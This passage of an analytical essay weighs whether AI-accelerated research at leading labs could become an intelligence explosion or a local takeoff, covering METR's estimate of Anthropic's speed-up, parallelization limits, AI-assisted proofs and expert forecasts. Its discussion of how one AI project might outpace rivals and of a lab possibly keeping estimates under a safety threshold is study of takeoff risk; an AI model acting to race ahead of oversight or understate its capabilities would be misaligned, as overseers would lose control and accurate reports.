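*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that the model was unusually large and that its jump in ability might therefore be temporary. This was plausible to people outside the company, but METR saw the company's training compute and rejected faster growth in it as the explanation for the jump. That finding is one of the most useful results of METR's access. However, chips are also used to run experiments and AIs that do research, and faster growth in those uses could speed up progress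 even if training compute stayed on trend.

Hiring at the same rate as before can't explain the change, because the leading companies had already been growing their staff about 2.4-fold a year, and that growth helped produce the old pace. For hiring to explain it, Anthropic would have had to hire faster than before or hire much better people. METR had the staff numbers and still attributed most of the increase to AI, though with substantial uncertainty.

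**New training methods.** Reasoning models caused the acceleration that Epoch AI found, and a later improvement in training could have caused part of this one. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of AI, since AI may have helped to find the improvement. METR suspects that other factors mattered more in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation.

Companies train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks consist largely of such problems, so scores can rise faster than general ability. METR was therefore right to limit its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which do not include deciding which experiment to run next.

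The combined growth rate of several companies can rise even when no single company's does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, a chart of the world's best models can show acceleration when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company has sped up. METR's main estimate avoids this problem by following a single company.

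**Commercial interest.** Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Investors might well like a company whose product improves itself, which is a reason to discount the eightfold rise in code and the 52-fold speed-up, since nobody outside the company has audited either figure.

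In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic published a document saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a confidential version, the company gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and called a higher value plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI, so the company may have had a motive to keep its estimate under 2 as well as a motive to boast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

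### One doubling and three possible futures

Imagine a graph with time along the bottom and a capability index up the side. The line climbs steadily by 10 points a year until October 2025. Then it bends, and over the next year it climbs by 20. The invented scores below continue this line in three ways:

| October | The speed-up fades | The speed-up lasts | The speed-up repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
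| 2024 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 2025 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 2026 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 2027 | 170 | 180 | 200 |
| 2028 | 180 | 200 | 280 |

If the cause was a single good idea or an unusually large model, the line returns to its old slope and keeps the 10 extra points. If AI made researchers permanently more productive and keeps improving just enough to offset the harder problems, the line stays straight at its new slope. If each gain in ability doubles the pace again, the line curves upward into an intelligence explosion. All three cases produce the same scores up to October 2026, so no analysis of those scores could distinguish them.

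In practice METR had scores for several models within that year, and a steady rise after the first jump makes a fading speed-up less likely. It doesn't help to distinguish a lasting speed-up from a repeating one, which requires the pace to change a second time. With the scores above, the lines for those two are 10 points apart by April 2027 if each new slope begins at once, and 20 points apart by October. Real scores would be noisier, and the choice of difficulty scale could bend either line. The comparison would be much more convincing if Anthropic also published how much its staff and its compute for experiments had grown over the same months.

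## How a single researcher or project could outpace a field

A faster pace at Anthropic would count as foom only if one project also got far ahead of all the others. The nearest precedents are the few scientists who have each produced as much as large groups of their colleagues.

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each chemist had published over a decade and how many contributions a history of physics credited to each physicist. The number of people with n contributions was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 10,000 people with one paper, that rule gives about 100 with ten papers and one with a hundred.

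William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found similar inequality inside research laboratories in 1957 and suggested a reason for it. To publish a paper, a researcher has to think of a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, and clear several more hurdles, eight in all. If these abilities multiply, someone who is 50 percent better at each of them publishes about 26 times as much:

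1.5⁸ ≈ 26

A huge difference in output therefore doesn't require a huge difference in any one ability. But a weakness in one ability can offset strengths in many others. An AI that was twice as good as a person at seven of the steps, but a hundredth as good at choosing problems, would produce only about 1.3 times as much.

Paper counts are a crude measure of productivity, since the head of a laboratory is often listed as an author on other people's work. They also don't show whether the most productive scientists were ahead of their time or just did more of what everyone else was doing.

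### Einstein and Hilbert

The usual example of a researcher far ahead of the field is Albert Einstein, who worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that Einstein was reasonable to be confident in the theory before astronomers had tested its prediction about starlight, because picking out the right equations from so many possible ones already takes a great deal of evidence. If so, a good enough mind needs much less data than a field normally uses, and could get ahead without waiting for experiments.

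Einstein got a long way on little data, but he had help. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and old friend, introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann and others had worked out in the 19th century. In the summer of 1915, David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in Göttingen. Hilbert submitted his own paper on the equations of gravity on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations.

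Historians disagree about how much of the final result Hilbert's first version contained, but Hilbert credited general relativity to Einstein. Einstein was years ahead on the physical idea, but probably no more than weeks ahead on the last step once a mathematician of Hilbert's ability knew what to look for.

Near-ties like this are common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus, the telephone and natural selection. Robert Merton reported on 264 cases in 1961, including 179 with two discoverers and two with nine. Such lists can't show what share of all discoveries were ties, because nobody has counted the rest. Merton thought the lists undercount ties, since scientists often abandon a project when someone else publishes the answer.

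Merton also went through about 400 papers by the physicist Lord Kelvin and found 32 discoveries that other people had made too. It took 30 other scientists, some of them very able, to match what Kelvin did alone, but physics would have had all 32 discoveries without him.

### Faster thinkers and more of them

An AI project could run its researchers faster than people think, and it could run many copies of them. Speed is worth more than numbers, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, while a fast researcher knows everything they have already tried. In Jones's equation, λ describes this loss. If λ is 0.5, a field of 1,000 researchers makes progress this many times as fast as one researcher:

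1,000^0.5 ≈ 32

One researcher who thought 32 times faster would keep up with the whole field, provided that the work consisted only of thinking. The answer depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Speed needed to match 1,000 researchers | Speed needed to match a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times | 63 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.8 | 251 times | 63,000 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

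Davidson and Houlden's model starts with 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.5, research becomes about 164 times faster (30 × √30). Running 900 copies at human speed would provide the same labour but make research only 30 times faster (√900).

The number of copies could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the company could run the equivalent of

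10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the estimated workforce ranges from 2 million to 200 million. If λ is 0.5, so that research speed grows with the square root of workforce size, that workforce would make progress about 45 to 450 times as fast as a field of 1,000 people.

The estimate assumes AI systems that match top researchers and cost no more to run than today's. The figure of 500,000 tokens measures how much the models wrote in a working day, regardless of whether the work was as good as a person's. OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to put all of that computing power into research, but even 1 percent of it would provide a workforce of at least 20,000.

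### How many can work at once

Economist Trammell (2026) of Epoch AI argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers can't speed up a project without limit, as a constant λ would imply. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them, and repeat the process several times.

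His paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* therefore adds a new quantity to the usual model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people or AIs divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The pace of research then depends on the number of researchers or the number that can usefully work at once, whichever is smaller.

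Suppose that, with today's tools, only 10,000 AI researchers can work usefully on a problem at once. With λ at 0.5, 2 million researchers would then work 100 times as fast as one person, instead of 1,400 times. A rival with a hundredth of the chips could run 20,000 researchers, which is still above the limit, so it would work just as fast. A low limit would make it much harder for the company with the most chips to outpace its rivals.

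The ceiling can rise, since the AI researchers can also work on better coordination. If it rises at least as quickly as the workforce grows, Trammell's model gives the same results as the usual one. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but the acceleration doesn't last.

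Nobody has measured the limit on how far one project could outpace a field. AIs that do research should start with a big advantage over people, because a new copy begins with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. All the copies can learn from one copy's mistake within minutes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, draws on Brooks's law, a software engineering rule that communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. Copies have less to communicate because they start out knowing the same things.

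They are also likely to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, who disagreed about it for decades. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says today's are much less varied.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. The time is fixed because progress also slows as the easy ideas run out, and a longer run would make that slowdown hard to separate from the effect of group size. The group size at which extra agents stopped helping would be a first estimate of the ceiling. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

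### Work that stays slow

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also limits what fast thinking can achieve. If 90 percent of a research project runs 100 times faster and the other 10 percent does not, the whole project runs only about nine times faster:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

The slow tenth now takes 92 percent of the time. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, the slow part is the part of a task that is new and so still needs human judgement. In AI research, it could equally be a training run.

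Researchers can partly escape this limit by doing more of the work that has sped up. If they still spend a tenth of each day on the slow part, but get through a hundred times as much of the fast part in the remaining time, they do about 90 times as much work in a day. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law. It applies to a mathematician who can explore a hundred times as many approaches before the weekly meeting, but not to an engineer who must wait three months to find out whether one model works.

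Better judgement about which ideas to test saves time and chips. Suppose that one idea in 100 works and that each takes a week to test. Someone who picks ideas at random needs about 100 weeks to find a good one. Someone whose judgement is right one time in ten needs about ten weeks and a tenth of the chip time. Tadepalli objects to standard growth models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is implausible, so is the idea that enough copies of a mediocre AI could overtake a field. Models have so far done badly at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer, so judgement may be a lone AI project's main weakness.

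Poor judgement matters much less, though, when a computer can check the answers. If an AI's attempts to solve a problem succeed one time in a thousand, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one correct solution after a thousand attempts. A person who needed a day to check each attempt would take almost three years to check them all, but an automatic checker can do it in the background. Mathematics is the clearest example, and in 2026 it provided the best evidence that a person working with AI can overtake a field.

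### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, it guarantees that a standard formula for the number of primes below a trillion is within about 1.1 million of the true count, which is about 37.6 billion.

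Claude had already tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, but in that attempt it accidentally found a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic described in August. The successful attempt on the 167-year-old problem took 41 days, from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November, according to the timeline that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, takes from Alpöge's announcement.

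Alpöge had meant to work on the hypothesis since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. He and Claude first worked on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new. He then guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof extends a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about polynomials. One step has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Claude proposed a very long chain of transformations that replaces it. Alpöge admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics.

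He published 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but people still have to make sure that it is the conclusion they wanted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers did this in a day:

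1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code, and it produced no errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof of their own that they can't accept a false one.

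One of the checkers went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log Sutherland kept at MIT (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A human referee reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months.

Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the result independently and is writing a version for human readers, with help from three companies' AI systems. The 22 November draft has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

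One mathematician with an AI therefore got ahead of everyone who had worked on the most famous problem in the subject. This is strong evidence that AI can put a very small team ahead of a whole field, at least where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about what one person or project can do alone, because Alpöge used Mathlib, Stepanov's method, OpenAI's October result and a model built by a large company. He also hasn't said how much computing power the search took.

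### A faster way to connect a network

Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that computer scientists had worked on for decades. Given a set of towns and the cost of each possible road between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns. The new algorithm finds it in time proportional to the number of possible roads, without making random choices.

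Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify. The practical gain is small, because an algorithm that used random choices had reached the same speed in the 1990s, and one that didn't use them had come extremely close by 2000. But many experts had tried to close the remaining gap.

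None of the three needed to work at an AI company. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month, so other researchers could have asked it the same question. Any lead the three had over their colleagues came from asking first and recognising a good answer, and they gave up that lead when they published.

Neither the proof nor the algorithm is an example of recursive self-improvement. Proving the Riemann hypothesis did not make Claude better at mathematics, and a faster way to find spanning trees does not make GPT-6.2 Astra faster or more intelligent.

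Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is worried about the training methods rather than the theorem. He argues that these methods should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. Williams thinks this is possible, but that the ability may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming. Public records of optimisation, the area closest to AI research, showed no acceleration up to August. They end before the autumn's results, so the 2027 records would be a good test of Yudkowsky's argument.

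### Ties between companies

AI has not ended simultaneous discovery. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

In late October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. By October 28, when Computational Complexity published *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Anthropic had followed with its own paper and two researchers had posted simpler proofs.

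On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to calculate than the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of a table with n rows takes at least about exp(log^(4/3) n) steps, while OpenAI's shows that it takes at least about exp(log^(5/4) n). The different bounds suggest that neither company had simply copied the other.

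Even on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude may turn out to have had only a small lead. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a different proof, and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. His 940-page manuscript is, by his own account, far from ready. It shows very little unless it can be repaired, in which case a single person without AI was perhaps a year behind Alpöge and Claude.

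These ties suggest that on some problems the two leading companies are only days or weeks apart, while both are far ahead of mathematicians who work without AI. The ties count against a local takeoff, in which one company would keep finding things that its closest rival couldn't. The evidence is imperfect because companies choose when to publish. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in computer science, has the date 23 September in its file name, but the company released it on 6 October. If a company holds back a result until a rival announces the same one, the two will seem to have tied even if one was months ahead.

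### What wears a lead down

Researchers usually get ahead by using other people's work. For example, Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress on Navier–Stokes built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. A project that makes a fifth of the discoveries in its field and loses access to the rest has to make discoveries five times as fast to keep advancing at its old pace. A secretive company can avoid this slowdown by reading what others publish while publishing nothing itself, but only until its rivals also stop publishing.

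Publishing results doesn't always end a lead immediately. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 372 results, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A company whose AI systems understand such results can build on them before human readers understand them, though rival companies also have AI systems to read them.

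Chips limit how far a leader can get ahead of all its rivals together. Suppose one company has 20 percent of the world's AI chips. It would need software four times as efficient as everyone else's to run as many AI researchers as all the others combined. At the recent pace of four doublings a year, that takes a six-month lead. The others would duplicate some of each other's work, so a shorter lead might be enough.

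Experiments also take time that extra copies of an AI researcher cannot remove. Trammell notes that some training calculations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each experiment finish sooner. If two companies each need three months to train their next model and one starts a month earlier, it finishes only a month earlier, even if it has ten times as many AI researchers.

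The best-measured limit on a developer's lead is how quickly others catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading companies use stronger models internally before releasing them.

A four-month lag could give the leader a much larger advantage during a fast takeoff, unless followers also catch up faster. At four doublings of software efficiency a year, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as efficient as the followers'. In the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's model, efficiency doubles 26 times in the first year. If followers still need four months to catch up, the leader's software will be about 400 times as efficient. But if catching up takes a fixed amount of research, and the followers' AI systems speed up that research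 just as much, the lag will shrink to about 19 days.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on why followers are behind. As AI improves, followers should figure out new methods faster, but they still have to wait as long as before for chips or for a rival's next release. Ideas also spread when people change jobs. Trammell points out that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start a competitor, so leading companies may find it easier to keep their methods secret as AI replaces their human staff.

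## What experts believe and how past forecasts have fared

Many of the measurements that would show how fast a takeoff could be are company secrets, and others have never been made. People therefore often rely on what experts expect instead.

### The largest survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, 15 percent of those contacted.

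In one question, respondents rated how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems did nearly all research and development, better AI would speed up technology, including AI itself, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median answer was an even chance, defined in the survey as 41 to 60 percent.

Two other questions asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were:

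| Event | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology advances dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at every profession | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong, but did not expect a fast takeoff. These answers are compatible because the argument is only about what the feedback *could* do, and its time frame is five years rather than two.

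The medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the last figure was 50 percent in 2016. This stability is surprising, because AI went from playing Go to writing essays and code in those seven years. It may be reasonable, since better language models are stronger evidence about when AI will match people than about what happens next. But it may also mean that the answers never depended much on evidence.

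Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at all *tasks*, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked about all *occupations*, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem. Most respondents were experts on AI but not on this subject, since only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

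### Interviews and a forecasting pilot

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

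The figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor guide to the field as a whole, because Field and colleagues looked for people who work on the subject, and people who work on a possibility usually take it seriously. The researchers invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", looking through relevant workshops, and asking for recommendations.

The split between company and university researchers is hard to interpret. Company researchers see models that academics can't, but they may also have joined a company because they already expected AI to transform the world. The interviews don't show how much each of these explains the split.

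METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a smaller study with a more precise question. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

METR measured progress by effective compute, the compute that the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model. If a company uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much as before, effective compute has quadrupled. The forecasters had to say whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it grew tenfold a year during those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that growth in two.

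| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a tripling | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. But the experts' median hardly changed, which is odd if they thought automated research was the main route to a tripling. With only eight experts, one or two unusual answers could explain this, and METR calls some of the combined figures fragile.

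The last period that counts begins in January 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. That estimate uses a different measure and a later baseline, so it doesn't resolve the question, but it does make 8 percent look low.

### Twenty-two signatures

The most prominent statement of expert opinion is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Four authors list an AI company as an employer: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Anton Korinek, an economist at both Anthropic and the University of Virginia.

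They write that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. This could trigger an intelligence explosion, so they want governments to prepare urgently. They add that productivity gains so far are too small to trigger an explosion, but newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

In the paper, Chan and colleagues call the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed", and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training runs would hold back progress. They also allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

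The paper gives no probability that an intelligence explosion will happen, so both someone who put it at 10 percent and someone who put it at 90 percent could sign. The signatures are therefore strong evidence that some very senior researchers take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence that they expect it.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the paper, also produced some of the best-known estimates of the returns to AI research. A reader who treats the paper and those estimates as separate reasons to expect an explosion is partly counting the same people twice.

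### The 2008 debate, scored

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about several things that would happen before any takeoff, so it is possible to check who was right:

| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand | Almost no chance of working well | A promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| What arrives first | AI programs | Computer copies of human brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
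| Main source of progress | A few deep insights | Better hardware and many small improvements | Mostly Hanson |
| Sharing between AI systems | Hard, because designs differ too much | Easy, because designs will converge | Mostly Hanson |

The first two items are fairly clear. Language models have outclassed Cyc at nearly everything, and nobody is close to copying a human brain.

People still argue about the third. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the compute behind the largest AI models doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and most of the big advances depended on that growth. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a clever enough programmer might still have managed with a desktop. This could be true, but a claim about what is possible would not have helped anyone in 2008 predict what researchers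 would do.

The fourth item depends on what counts as sharing. Nearly every leading developer now uses the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. Hanson expected this kind of convergence. But developers still train many models from scratch, and it is hard to merge what two separately trained models have learned, as Yudkowsky expected.

The spread of methods matters more for a local takeoff than the merging of models, because shared methods let followers catch up. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's improvements to itself would stay with that AI, partly because no other system would be similar enough to use them, but this argument is now much weaker.

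None of these items tests the speed of a takeoff, so Yudkowsky could be wrong about desktops and still be right about foom. The record is still a reason to be careful with his method, because he based his view that hardware matters little partly on the evolution of the brain, which he also uses to argue for foom. Hanson relied on how ordinary technologies develop and did better on hardware and sharing, though he also admired Cyc.

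### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a fictional leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Its dates and numbers make it easier to score than the 2008 debate.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first year with what happened:

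| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's head start over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group judged that its numerical measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, averaged over categories such as compute and revenue. The average over individual predictions is 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The leader's small head start is some evidence against a local takeoff, in which the leader should be getting further ahead.

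The group's own forecasts became later during 2025, but in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed and that better modelling had made its members "somewhat more confident".

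Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to calculate that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They put this five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027.

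The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. If software supplies half of all progress, this makes overall progress about 1.45 times as fast:

(1.9 + 1) / 2 = 1.45

The 1.7-fold figure is therefore ahead of the scenario. But METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80 percent of that smaller rise, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold, and progress would be behind the scenario. Whether progress is ahead of or behind *AI 2027* now depends mostly on an uncertain estimate of Anthropic's pace.

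*AI 2027* has so far been roughly right about the lead-up to a takeoff, which is impressive for such a detailed scenario. But it sets the takeoff itself in 2027, so its forecast of the takeoff's speed remains untested. The same is true of *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that predicts an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists that prediction as pending.

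### Forecasters have mostly been too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
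| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters more so. But both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

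All four outcomes followed largely from better language models, so they are not independent. Multiplying their ratios as if they were would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The real ratio is probably much closer to that for a single outcome, which is between 2 and 4.

The institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, and the pattern has continued. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

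In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The largest surprise was in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, or about 6 percent a year at a steady rate. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

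Not every group has underestimated AI progress. In a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was "about right on benchmarks", according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but too low on revenue. Respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81 percent.

People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the chance of a fast takeoff, but the first mistake doesn't imply the second, because AI could improve at a steady rate that was higher than they thought. The institute also found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule works well until the trend changes, so its success can't show whether a change is coming.

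### Why a few people might see what a field misses

When XiXiDu asked for data in 2010, most of the people warning about a takeoff were outside the AI profession. Sceptics reasonably asked why a small non-profit would have noticed something thousands of AI researchers had missed.

The force of this question depends on whether the researchers had examined the idea. If 1,000 engineers inspect a bridge and call it safe, one person who disagrees is probably wrong, but their lack of concern means much less if they merely drive across it. AI researchers seem not to have examined the idea and rejected it. Even in 2023, few had thought hard about the timing of superhuman AI, and the median respondent to a 2016 survey led by Grace already gave the argument an even chance of being right.

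The question is now a much weaker objection to the milder claim that Chan and colleagues make. Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist surely understand how AI works.

Expert opinion is still some evidence against foom, which Chan and colleagues don't predict. The typical survey respondent thought even two years was probably too short for AI to get far beyond people, so anyone who expects foom still has to explain what most experts are missing. The new signatures also don't show that the arguments made in 2010 were right, since the paper relies largely on measurements that nobody had then.

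### How much agreement is worth

A thousand people who have all read the same newspaper are not a thousand witnesses. Statisticians describe this with a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth, where n is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation | 22 experts | 2,778 experts |
|---|---|---|
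| 0 | 22 | 2,778 |
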